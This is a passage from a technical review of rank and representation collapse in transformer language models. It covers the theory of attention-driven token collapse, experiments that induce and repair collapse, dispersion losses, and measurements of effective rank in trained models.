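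Wang and colleagues tested the cause by subtracting the plain average from the attention matrix, which suppressed the growth in similarity at initialisation. They also worked out that a fully collapsed model can do no better than predict each token according to how often it occurs in the training data, regardless of the preceding text. This result is the firmest theoretical link between collapse and failure. In a causal model the first token never receives information from the others, so if all the tokens end up identical to it, the model's predictions cannot depend on anything that came later. In training runs that collapsed, the loss stayed close to that of predicting from token frequencies alone.

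Feed-forward blocks can lose rank too. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) applied Roy and Vetterli's effective rank to the Jacobian of networks made of these blocks, with random weights and no attention. The Jacobian records how each number in the output changes with each number in the input. Without skip connections, its effective rank collapsed over 48 blocks. With a skip connection around every fourth block, it fell within each group of blocks and recovered at each skip. Effective rank also collapsed under Post-Norm but plateaued under Pre-Norm.

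Everett also describes a drawback of skip connections. They preserve rank by carrying the signal around the blocks, but the more they carry, the more the network behaves like a collection of shallow networks in parallel. Dong and colleagues reached the same conclusion by analyzing paths through the network. A high effective rank is therefore an unreliable sign of a healthy network, because it can mean that the later layers are doing little.

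### How far the theorems reach

Nearly all of these results assume either attention alone or random weights, and neither assumption holds for a trained language model. The assumption of random weights is harder to relax, because training can produce value matrices like those in the two-token example, heads that focus on particular tokens, and sinks with tiny value vectors. Each of these slows or prevents the averaging that the theorems describe. Giorlandino and Goldt's result on gradients holds only until the first update. They also find that the sequence as a whole does not collapse in causal models, and their theory approximates only the tokens late in a long text.

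Wu and colleagues' measurements of trained models fit this. In BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, the tokens kept full rank through the layers, with a smallest singular value clearly above zero, while their average cosine similarity rose. The theorems correctly predict this rise but not its end point, because the tokens of a trained model crowd into a narrow region without merging. Complete collapse seems to need an architecture that promotes it, such as deep Post-Norm or, in the small trained networks of *Force without transmission* (2026), a weakened skip connection.

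None of these theorems concerns the Fiedler value of an attention graph. Nait Saada and colleagues come closest with the spectral gap, but they take it from the attention matrix before training, without symmetrising the matrix or forming a Laplacian. If the matrix were symmetric, a small second eigenvalue would correspond to a Fiedler value near 1, so their collapse happens in a very well connected graph. Wu and colleagues use connectivity directly, but through the radius and the smallest weight. Lee uses the Cheeger inequality for graph networks, where the graph is undirected and given in advance, and extends the lesson to transformers by analogy.

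The second hypothesis therefore has much less theory behind it than the first. Mathematicians have shown when attention makes tokens too much alike, but no one in this literature has proved that a transformer with a low Fiedler value must fail at anything. The one exact formula that connects the Fiedler value to the tokens' vectors, 1 − λ₂, implies that differences between tokens survive when the value is low.

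## Experiments that change rank during training

Researchers have to change the rank during training and measure the loss to find out whether collapse harms a network as it learns and whether undoing it helps.

These experiments involve both the rank of the representations, which are the vectors a network computes for a given text, and the rank of the weight matrices, which contain the learned numbers it applies to every text. Either rank can be low while the other is high. If all the tokens have the same vector, multiplying them by a full-rank weight matrix leaves them identical to one another, so representations can collapse even when the weights have full rank. A block with low-rank weights can add to the representations in only a few directions, but the skip connection still carries whatever else the tokens contain, so the representations can keep a high rank.

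### Collapsing a network on purpose

Martin Hofmann and Patrick Mäder ran the most direct test in *Force without transmission*. They trained small language models with 12 or 24 blocks and 9 to 11 million parameters on web text, and multiplied the skip connection by a factor α. At α = 1 the network is an ordinary Pre-Norm transformer. After 1,500 steps of normal training, they gradually lowered α to 0.02, so that almost nothing of a token's earlier representation survived a block. They centred the last block's token representations and tracked their stable rank, which was nearly 8 in healthy networks. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank was below 1.5.

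Eighteen networks settled into the collapsed state, eight in the main study and ten in a replication with new random seeds. In the main study, their loss was 1.73 to 1.94 nats above that of healthy networks trained on the same data, so the healthy networks typically gave the correct next token about six times the probability. The collapsed networks' loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats was barely better than the 7.64 of a model that uses only how often each token occurs, which is the limit Wang and colleagues had derived for complete collapse. Attention was close to uniform, with 94 to 99% of the maximum possible entropy, compared with 65 to 69% in healthy networks. None of the 18 recovered in 4,000 further steps of ordinary training with α still at 0.02.

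This is strong evidence that the collapsed state is harmful and persistent, but weaker evidence that low rank causes the harm, because Hofmann and Mäder changed the rank only by changing the skip connection. A weak skip connection is itself damaging. When they ran the weights of healthy networks at α = 0.02, the loss was 24 to 59 nats, far worse than in the collapsed networks.

The order of events doesn't settle the question either. Hofmann and Mäder predicted that two geometric markers of collapse would change before the loss did. But in all ten collapses in the main study, including two that recovered without intervention, the loss got halfway to its collapsed value no later than either marker did, so neither marker gave early warning. The changes came within a few measurements of one another, so the order might differ in a slower collapse.

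### Why a stronger push did not help

Hofmann and Mäder next tried to raise the rank directly, by adding a term to the loss that rewards spread-out tokens, while leaving α at 0.02. They wrote Q for the square root of the stable rank minus 1, so that Q is zero at complete collapse, and compared two terms:

- a penalty, 1 − Q²/(d − 1), where d is the length of the token vectors. Its slope shrinks to zero as Q does, so it pushes most weakly where the collapse is worst.
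- a hinge, max(0, s₀ − Q), where s₀ is the healthy value of Q. Its slope with respect to Q stays the same all the way down.

Neither term repaired any network in the main study or the replication. A third term, based on the cosine similarity between tokens, also failed, as did 32 further runs in which the added gradient was exempt from the usual cap on gradient size and the hinge was up to ten times as strong.

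The hinge was not too weak, because its gradient at the weights was about 9% as large as that of the ordinary loss, and 31% as large at four times the strength. The penalty's gradient was only 0.3% as large. Hofmann and Mäder therefore measured where in the network each gradient arrived. The table gives the size of each gradient at the attention weights of the 12-block networks.

| Gradient | First block | Last block |
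|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, healthy network | about 0.07 | about 0.07 |
| Ordinary loss, collapsed network | 0.00000001 | 0.008 |
| Hinge, collapsed network | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

To separate the tokens again, the network has to change its query and key weights, which determine where each token attends. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, these weights received a gradient below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. This vanishing gradient, known from the theory of untrained networks, also occurred in these trained ones. The hinge acted strongly on the first block, where the tokens still differed a little, and hardly at all on the later blocks that completed the collapse. When the runs with the hinge ended, the stable rank was 8 to 9 in the first block but 1.6 to 2.7 in the middle one.

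### Recovery of the rank without recovery of the loss

Raising α back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 networks. When Hofmann and Mäder set α to 1 in a single step, the gradient on the query and key weights rose by a factor of roughly ten million or more in every block, before any weight had changed. At that moment, the rank was above the recovery threshold of half the healthy value in only 4 of the 18 networks. The other 14 needed further training to recover.

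Collapse and recovery happened at very different values of α. The networks collapsed when α fell to between 0.02 and 0.03. When α was raised again, the 12-block networks of the main study recovered at values between 0.25 and 0.97, and the 24-block networks recovered only at 1. Because a gradual rise mixes the effect of α with the effect of time, the researchers repeated the test by raising α directly to a fixed value. All eight networks of the main study recovered at 0.6, seven recovered at 0.3, and only two recovered at 0.1, although every network had been healthy at 0.1 while α was falling.

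Delaying the change in α made recovery less likely. Of the five 24-block networks in the main study, four recovered when α was set to 0.3 immediately after collapse, and none did after 500 or more extra steps in the collapsed state. The replication gave the same counts, as Hofmann and Mäder had predicted. They did not determine what changes during the delay.

All 42 networks that recovered their rank after the skip connection was restored still finished with a higher loss than the healthy network at the same step. The gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.56 nats, with a median of 0.44. At the median gap, a network typically gave the correct token about two thirds of the probability that the healthy network gave it. Some of the gap may just be training time lost during the collapse, but someone monitoring only the rank would have concluded that these networks were repaired.

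### The learning-rate test and the missed predictions

If recovery depends on whether gradients reach the query and key weights, measuring those gradients should show which networks will recover. Hofmann and Mäder tested this twice, recording their predictions before the runs.

The first test used the ten replication networks. The researchers used the gradient just after α rose to 0.1 to predict each network's outcome, and they were right for eight, one short of their target of nine. They used the gradient after a rise to 0.3 to rank the recovery times, which worked about as well as they had hoped. But a much simpler measure, how far a network's loss exceeded a healthy network's, did equally well at both tasks.

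In the second test, they caused the collapse differently. They took eight healthy 24-block networks, left the skip connection alone, and multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by 16 for 200 updates. They then repeated the test with a factor of 32. The stable rank fell below 1.5 within ten updates, but the query and key weights still received far larger gradients than in the earlier collapse. After the 16-fold increase, all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. After the 32-fold increase, none recovered within 4,000 steps, although their rank was still rising.

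This fits the idea that recovery needs an open path for the gradient, but the measurement predicted recovery poorly. At the factor of 32, the threshold from the first test classified only three of the eight networks correctly. The main registered prediction was that networks with larger gradients would recover faster at the factor of 16. It also failed, with a rank correlation of −0.10, compared with 0.79 for the simple loss gap. The eight networks that recovered their rank finished with losses 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than those of copies that had never had the burst. In both experiments, then, networks with a healthy rank could still have a poor loss.

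It is unclear how far these results extend to large models, because the collapse occurred only when the skip connection was almost completely removed. The 12-block networks kept their rank even at α = 0.03, and nobody trains a working language model with its skip connections at 2% of their normal strength. With the skip connection intact, neither extreme weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) nor oversized initial weights produced a lasting collapse.

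### Spreading the tokens apart

The added loss terms failed in networks that had already collapsed. Healthier networks are easier to influence, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a benefit from a similar term in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They study "embedding condensation", in which a text's token vectors come to point in nearly the same direction as they pass through the layers.

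Liu and colleagues measure this with cosine similarity, not effective rank, and the two can disagree. The four tokens in the earlier example had a high cosine similarity but, after centring, the highest possible effective rank. Conversely, if half the tokens in a long text pointed one way and half the opposite way, the average cosine similarity would be about zero but the effective rank would be 1. A loss that lowers cosine similarity may also raise the effective rank, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether theirs does.

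Within each of five model families, they found less condensation in larger models. In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all the similarities in the late layers were close to 1, while in GPT-2 XL they stayed moderate. Their summary statistic, the rank correlation between layer number and average similarity, can mislead. A model whose similarity rose steadily from 0.10 to 0.12 would get the top score of 1, while a model that stayed at 0.95 throughout would show no trend. They also averaged the similarity over the last few layers and found the same but weaker pattern.

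Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each, changing only the width of the feed-forward blocks. The wider models again condensed less, so differences in depth, vector length and training data can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested whether small models inherit the geometry of a large one through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's output. Distilled Qwen2.5 models condensed about as much as ordinary ones.

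Neither result shows that condensation makes small models worse. To test this, the researchers continued training four existing models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with and without a dispersion loss, which is lower when the angles between token vectors are larger. They averaged the scores on ten language benchmarks over three random seeds.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | With dispersion loss | Gain from the added loss |
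|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 | 1.11 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the GPT-2 figure probably overstates the benefit because it comes from the best of seven settings of the loss, compared on the same ten benchmarks. The other six scored between 35.27 and 35.42, which would make the gain 0.3 to 0.5. On GPT-2, the dispersion loss also did not differ significantly from four other methods. One of them, active forgetting, periodically resets the token embeddings and has no term that spreads the vectors apart. The benefit could therefore come from the geometry or from disturbing the training in some useful way. The loss helped more when applied to the later half of the layers, where condensation is worse, which supports the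 geometric explanation.

*Dispersion Loss* (2026) also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The average score rose by 1.17 points, from 34.84 to 36.01. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose by 7.4 points. The other nine benchmarks rose by an average of 0.5 points, and four of them fell. On the project page, the team describes the gains as hard to separate from noise without formal tests and the pre-training experiments as thin. The team lists a stronger causal link between condensation and performance as future work.

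*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. They trained GPT-2 Small with an added loss term that pushes the final layer's vectors apart, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss (lower is better). After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 108.2 with the term and 111.3 without it at the highest learning rate they tried, and 82.0 and 83.0 at the lowest. Switching from the highest to the lowest learning rate without the term reduced perplexity by 28.3, about nine times the reduction from adding the term at the highest rate. The term helped more when they trained on both Wikipedia and computer code and used it to push the vectors for the two kinds of text apart. At the middle learning rate, it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 175.7 to 150.2. These runs are very short,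 and an early advantage can disappear with more training.

Both studies test cause more directly than weakening a skip connection does, because the added term acts on the vectors themselves. They make it plausible that crowded token vectors slightly reduce the performance of small models. The largest model that Liu and colleagues trained with the dispersion loss has 1.7 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work. Larger models condense less to begin with, so they may benefit less from the loss.

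### Changing the training recipe

Separate research studies the rank of weights, and much of it is about the unembedding matrix, the last weight matrix in a language model, which converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some small models in the open Pythia family get worse towards the end of a long training run, a problem known as saturation. Earlier researchers attributed this to the low effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

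Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, another open family, with 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, and varied the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. Models with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix usually had a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70), but there were many exceptions. For example, among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

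After statistically controlling for model size, data and the other training settings, the correlation shrinks to −0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of representations, using the last token's final vector across many texts, which gives only indirect evidence of collapse within a text. This rank had a raw correlation of 0.77 with loss, so models with higher rank tended to have higher loss. Model size and training length probably explain this, since the correlation drops to −0.01 after a simple adjustment for the two.

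Individual settings show how the raw correlation with the unembedding rank arises. Training on more data raised the effective rank and lowered the loss. Other changes pulled the two apart:

- Larger batches raised the effective rank throughout, but the loss fell at first and then rose again.
- Weaker weight decay lowered the effective rank, yet the two smallest sizes of model did best with it.
- Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, instead of close to zero, kept the effective rank higher and made the loss worse.

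To study saturation, the researchers trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model that matched Pythia-14M in everything except the arrangement of its attention and feed-forward blocks. Pythia-14M got worse late in training as its effective rank fell sharply. The OLMo model did not get worse, and its effective rank did not fall sharply. A second version of the OLMo model, trained on less data with small batches, reached a much lower effective rank than the first but still did not get worse.

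Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. The second version shows that it isn't sufficient, but showing that it isn't necessary would require a model that saturates while its rank stays high, and this comparison contains none. The 108 models also don't isolate the effect of rank, because changing batch size or weight decay alters much else. Kulkarni and colleagues call for studies that manipulate rank directly. Low rank may matter for quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models performed well despite a very low effective rank, but deteriorated badly after quantisation. The study included no model above 75 million parameters, so it doesn't establish whether the findings hold for large models. Effective rank also varied less with batch size in its larger models, so the pattern could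 weaken with scale.

### Forcing the weights to have low rank

Some experiments have directly manipulated rank in grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples quickly and only much later starts to get new examples right. In grokking, low rank accompanies success. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the effective rank of the weights reaches its minimum as the network begins to generalise. Several researchers have proposed that a pressure towards simple, low-rank solutions causes the network to generalise.

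In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The 29 networks that generalised all memorised their training data within 250 steps, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new examples. The effective rank of the feed-forward block's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether that came early or late. Excluding an early decline seen in every network, effective rank fell over the whole run by about 60% in the networks that generalised and by 15 to 23% in seven that only memorised.

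Rank starts to fall after generalisation has begun but before it is complete. The fall began about 1,900 steps before the 95% mark, when accuracy on new examples averaged 34%. This order is evidence against falling rank as the trigger for generalisation, but falling rank could still help complete it.

Mehendale and Chopra then capped the rank from the start by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Writing it this way changes how the matrix is trained even when the cap is too high to restrict its rank, so they compared each capped network with an uncapped one that also used a product of two matrices. The table shows how many of five networks generalised and the average step at which those networks reached 95%.

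| Cap on rank | Feed-forward input weights | Embedding weights |
|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 5 of 5 (step 14,100) | 5 of 5 (step 18,050) |
| 32 | 5 of 5 (14,350) | 1 of 5 (15,750) |
| 24 | 4 of 5 (16,312) | 4 of 5 (16,312) |
| 16 | 3 of 5 (16,417) | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 (12,500) | none |

The finished networks need only about 13 directions of the feed-forward input weights and 8 of the embedding weights to keep their accuracy. Most of these caps allowed that many directions, yet they still delayed or prevented generalisation. Perhaps a network needs more directions to find a solution that generalises than to represent it. With five networks per row, the details are noisy, as in the embedding results for 32 and 24, and the average steps exclude the networks that never generalised.

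In a second kind of network, without attention, writing the first weight matrix as a product of matrices cut the time to generalise from about 12,500 steps to 1,700, with no limit on rank. With the rank capped at 64, it took 2,450 steps. The cap therefore delayed generalisation relative to the uncapped product, which is the proper control, even though the capped network was about five times faster than the ordinary one.

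This is the cleanest test of whether low weight rank has a causal effect, because the researchers set the rank themselves and controlled for the side effects of doing so. Imposing low rank from the start did not make the networks generalise sooner. The experiment does not show what would happen if the fall in rank were blocked partway through training. Because the networks have one layer and learn arithmetic, the result is only a reason for caution when interpreting language models, since a falling weight rank can be a sign that learning is going well.

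Changing an optimiser setting alone can also change the rank. Mehendale and Chopra continued training the attention-free networks after they had generalised, and changed only ε, a tiny constant in the optimiser's formula. The effective rank of the first weight matrix ended at 117.8 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and at 94.7 with ε = 10⁻⁹.

### Restoring weight rank in larger models

The largest of these interventions raises the rank of weights. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) study training runs that fail because the gradients suddenly explode. In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the weight matrices dropped sharply before the explosion.

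Their explanation starts from the definition of stable rank. The largest singular value of a matrix equals its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values) divided by the square root of its stable rank. If the norm stays fixed, a fall in stable rank from 100 to 4 makes the largest singular value five times as large, so the layer can amplify some signals much more strongly. If neighbouring layers amplify the same directions, the amplification multiplies with depth, and the gradients grow in the same way.

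The remedy is to make all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix equal, typically every 100 steps, and then rescale the matrix to its previous overall size. In tests on four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training failed every time, and training with the remedy remained stable. The remedy also worked when applied only to the attention weights, but not when applied only to the feed-forward weights.

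This is good evidence that the operation prevents a real training failure, at a scale far beyond the other experiments on weight rank. It is weaker evidence about rank itself, because with the overall size fixed, raising the stable rank is the same change as lowering the largest singular value, and the explanation by Ren and colleagues depends on the singular value. A method that limited only that value could separate the two. The failure also differs from the one Hofmann and Mäder produced, because their collapsed networks had too little gradient in the weights that needed to change, while these runs had far too much.

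## Effective rank in trained models

Trained language models can work well with low effective rank, so a low value is not a reliable sign of failure. Rank rises and falls during normal training, some parts of a healthy network have low rank throughout, and the middle layers of good models can look almost completely collapsed. Most of the evidence comes from measuring rank rather than changing it, so we can infer little from it about cause and effect.

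### From vision models to language models

The term "dimensional collapse" comes from computer vision. Jing and colleagues used it in 2021 for networks that learn from unlabelled images and whose image vectors fill only part of the available space. These networks learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image, which they could do by giving every image the same vector. Vision researchers had good reason to treat a shrinking space as a warning. A language model has no such shortcut, because it would predict the next token badly if it represented every text identically.

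Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, a measure based on effective rank, in 2023 to judge vision models trained without labels. Li, Agrawal and colleagues applied it to language models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025). They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each model, took the last-layer vector for each text's final token, and computed the effective rank of the covariance matrix of these vectors. This version of RankMe uses the squared singular values.

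RankMe uses one vector per text, so it can't show whether the token representations within a text have merged. It also needs about 10,000 texts, so it describes a model as a whole and doesn't show whether the rank of a single answer can reveal an error.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured RankMe at successive checkpoints of the Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but the rank went through three phases:

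1. While the learning rate was still ramping up, the rank collapsed rapidly.
2. It then expanded two- to threefold.
3. Later it fell again, as the variance became more concentrated in the leading directions.

The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers. In OLMo-2 7B, further rounds of expansion and compression may follow late in training.

To find out what the models were learning in each phase, the researchers compared the models' predictions with those of a simple lookup method, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually came next. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that run was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases, so agreement with the lookup mostly reflects memorised short phrases. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, agreement grew while the rank expanded, peaked near the end of the expansion,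 and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the later compression. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement came during the compression, when the rank was falling. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to use longer contexts during this phase.

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy was higher when RankMe was lower, with correlations from −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B to −0.89 in Pythia-6.9B. This doesn't show that low rank helps, because accuracy rises with training and so correlates with almost anything that changes steadily over the same period. Accuracy also rose during the expansion, when RankMe was increasing, so the negative sign probably reflects how many of the checkpoints come from the last phase. The researchers call their findings primarily correlational.

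They also built a small model to explain why the rank should rise and then fall. A linear map turns each input into a few features, and a classifier uses the features to score the classes, which stand for tokens. The model learns to separate the common classes first, and the features spread out as its predictions for them become more confident. The rare classes come later, and because there are fewer features than classes, the model has to encode them along directions already in use. Each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its current size times a factor that depends on the prediction errors, so the largest one can grow faster than the rest, and the effective rank falls.

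The rank fell only when some classes were more common than others and there was a shortage of features. When the researchers removed either condition, the rank grew and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of entries in a vector. The small model has no attention and treats its inputs as independent, so it shows that ordinary learning can produce the pattern but doesn't show that the pattern arises this way in a transformer.

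### Why a fixed threshold fails

Suppose a model's RankMe climbs from 100 to 250 during the expansion and then falls to 180. The model is much better at the end than when RankMe first reached 180. An alarm that triggers below 200 would flag the finished model but miss some weaker earlier checkpoints. An alarm for falling rank would also be unreliable, because it would trigger throughout the phase in which TriviaQA accuracy improves most. It would also trigger during the initial collapse, when the loss is decreasing.

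Comparing a run with a healthy run of the same model at the same step avoids this problem. Based on their 108 small models, Kulkarni and colleagues similarly recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings, and also checking performance on tasks. They advise against stopping a training run just because its effective rank is falling, since some of their best models had a fairly low one.

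### The directions that dominate the count

RankMe gives more weight to directions with more variance, but a task may depend on others. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting some directions from the representations and measuring accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among the four options gives 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
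| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The ten directions with the most variance are neither sufficient nor necessary for the task. The researchers take this as a reason to use measures that cover the whole spectrum, such as RankMe, instead of only the top directions. This result also shows a weakness of RankMe, which would fall if the top ten directions grew and all the others stayed the same, even though the directions that matter for SciQ would be intact.

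### Rank after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Li and colleagues tracked RankMe in Llama-3.1-8B through the three stages of one recipe for this training, Tülu 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, steadily raised RankMe. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, also steadily raised RankMe. The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, steadily lowered it. This method rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

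All three are standard ways to improve a model, yet they move the rank in different directions. The researchers also tested the effect of reinforcement learning on problems from a mathematics competition, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. Li and colleagues connect the lower rank with less varied answers, which hurt only when the model has many attempts.

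They also found a possible drawback of high rank. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same chat data. The later checkpoints had a higher RankMe and fitted new examples of that data better, but did worse on a different chat dataset. Against models fine-tuned on this second dataset, the checkpoints' win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on. The later checkpoints had also trained for longer, which alone could explain the difference.

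### Where low rank is normal

Effective rank also differs between parts of a network. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million vectors each from the output of an attention block, the output of a feed-forward block, and the residual stream (the running token representation carried by the skip connections). They centred the data, applied Roy and Vetterli's original formula, and found that attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the other two. The gap appeared across layers and datasets, and in models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

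They also tested how many directions the model needs by replacing the vectors in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with zeros and then restoring the directions one at a time, starting with the largest.

| Vectors | Effective rank, share of dimensions | Share of dimensions needed to recover 99% of the lost performance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 39.1% |
| Feed-forward output | about 90% | 95.3% |
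| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

Part of the reason is the output projection, a learned matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs. Each head can write to only a limited number of directions, and these directions overlap between heads, so together the heads cover less than the whole space. Wang and colleagues found that the output projection compresses the combined result further.

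The low rank of the attention outputs made them harder to study with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into features that researchers hope to interpret. Many of these features never become active, and these dead features were more common where the effective rank was low. Starting the features inside the directions that the attention output uses, together with a change of optimiser, reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million features. These results do not suggest that low-rank attention outputs harm the language model itself, since the skip connection preserves the rest of the representation.

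Query and key vectors also use only some of their available dimensions. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) reports an effective rank of about 50 to 60 out of 128 for these vectors in Qwen3-0.6B, with keys slightly lower than queries. The paper defines effective rank as the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the vectors' total squared size, so this result is not comparable with the 60% for attention outputs.

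### Middle layers that look collapsed

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied working models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They computed the entropy of the squared singular values of the token representations, one text at a time. In the middle layers of many models, this entropy dropped almost to zero, which corresponds to an effective rank close to 1.

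The cause was a single token, the special marker that models often place at the beginning of every text. In these layers, its vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers proved that this growth alone makes the entropy low. Let c be the squared length of the marker's vector divided by the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths. The top direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length, which is 99% at c = 100, and it holds more if the other vectors partly align with the marker.

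Effective rank can be misleading when one vector is much longer than the rest. In the earlier example of eleven vectors at right angles, one of them 100 times as long as the others, the effective rank is 1.67 when calculated from the singular values and 1.01 when calculated from their squares. Without the long vector, it is 10 by either method, so the measured collapse comes entirely from that vector.

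Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the marker token only, in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 in the layers where it had fallen to 0.02, and the attention sinks at the marker disappeared. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing a model's normalisation can suppress the enormous vectors without removing the sinks.

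The residual stream can have an effective rank of 90% of its dimension in one study and nearly 1 in another because the studies measured it differently. Wang and colleagues centred their data, pooled many texts and excluded vectors of extreme length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured each text separately and included the beginning-of-sequence marker.

The layers that look collapsed are also useful. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the vectors from every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. An intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. In the Pythia models, the entropy within a text also dips near the middle. Across models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger ones. It also deepened during training, so by this measure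 better models have lower rank in their middle layers.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read next-token predictions directly from intermediate layers, the predictions kept improving up to the last layer, where the entropy had recovered. They propose that compression suits tasks that need only the gist of a text, while generating text requires later layers to restore the detail. Their own analysis weakens the claim about compression, because if the drop in entropy mostly reflects the length of one vector, the other tokens may not have lost any detail.

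Skean and colleagues report that entropy and several related measures correlate strongly with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. Their correlation measure runs from 0 to 1, so it shows strength but not direction. Their fine-tuning results suggest that the direction varies. Two versions of Llama 3 8B adapted to produce better text embeddings were both more stable than the original under small changes to the text, but one had higher entropy and the other had lower. Entropy also depends on the input, since repeating tokens in a text lowers it in the middle layers.

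### What counts as low

A rank can look low because the sample is small or the vectors are unevenly distributed. Balasubramanian (2026) accounted for this in *All Routes Lead to Collapse* by comparing the keys of nine GPT-2 and Pythia models with two baselines. He took 150 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each and measured the share of variation among the keys that lies in the top eight directions. A higher share means a lower rank.

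The first baseline replaces the keys with random Gaussian vectors of the same mean and variance. The top eight of the 64 directions then hold 0.294 of the variation, rather than an even share of 0.125, because with only 128 tokens chance makes some directions larger than others. The second baseline shuffles the token positions within each text, which is meant to keep the overall distribution of the keys while removing whatever depends on token order.

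| Model | Measured | Shuffled | Gaussian | Measured minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.260 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 | 0.322 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 | 0.066 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.572 | 0.370 | 0.160 | 0.202 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 | 0.214 |

All nine models exceed both baselines, so their keys have a low rank. But the raw shares don't show where token structure matters most. Pythia 160M has the highest share, 0.885, yet shuffling reproduces 0.819 of it, so most of its apparent collapse doesn't come from learned token structure. Shuffling removes a larger part of the share in the bigger Pythia models, although their raw shares are lower.

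The shuffled baseline is also hard to interpret. Reordering a set of key vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so it couldn't change this measure. The shuffle must do something more than the paper describes, such as reordering the text before the model reads it, and the exact meaning of the last column depends on what that is. The shuffled share also partly reflects learning, because training shapes the overall distribution of the keys. Separating out that part would require a comparison with untrained models.

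### Comparing models with one another

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compared token representations in trained and untrained models. They measured the participation ratio within each of 96 long documents, after centring the data and dropping the first few tokens and any with extreme lengths. They also measured how far each document's average vector lay from the average of the others, relative to the spread within the document.

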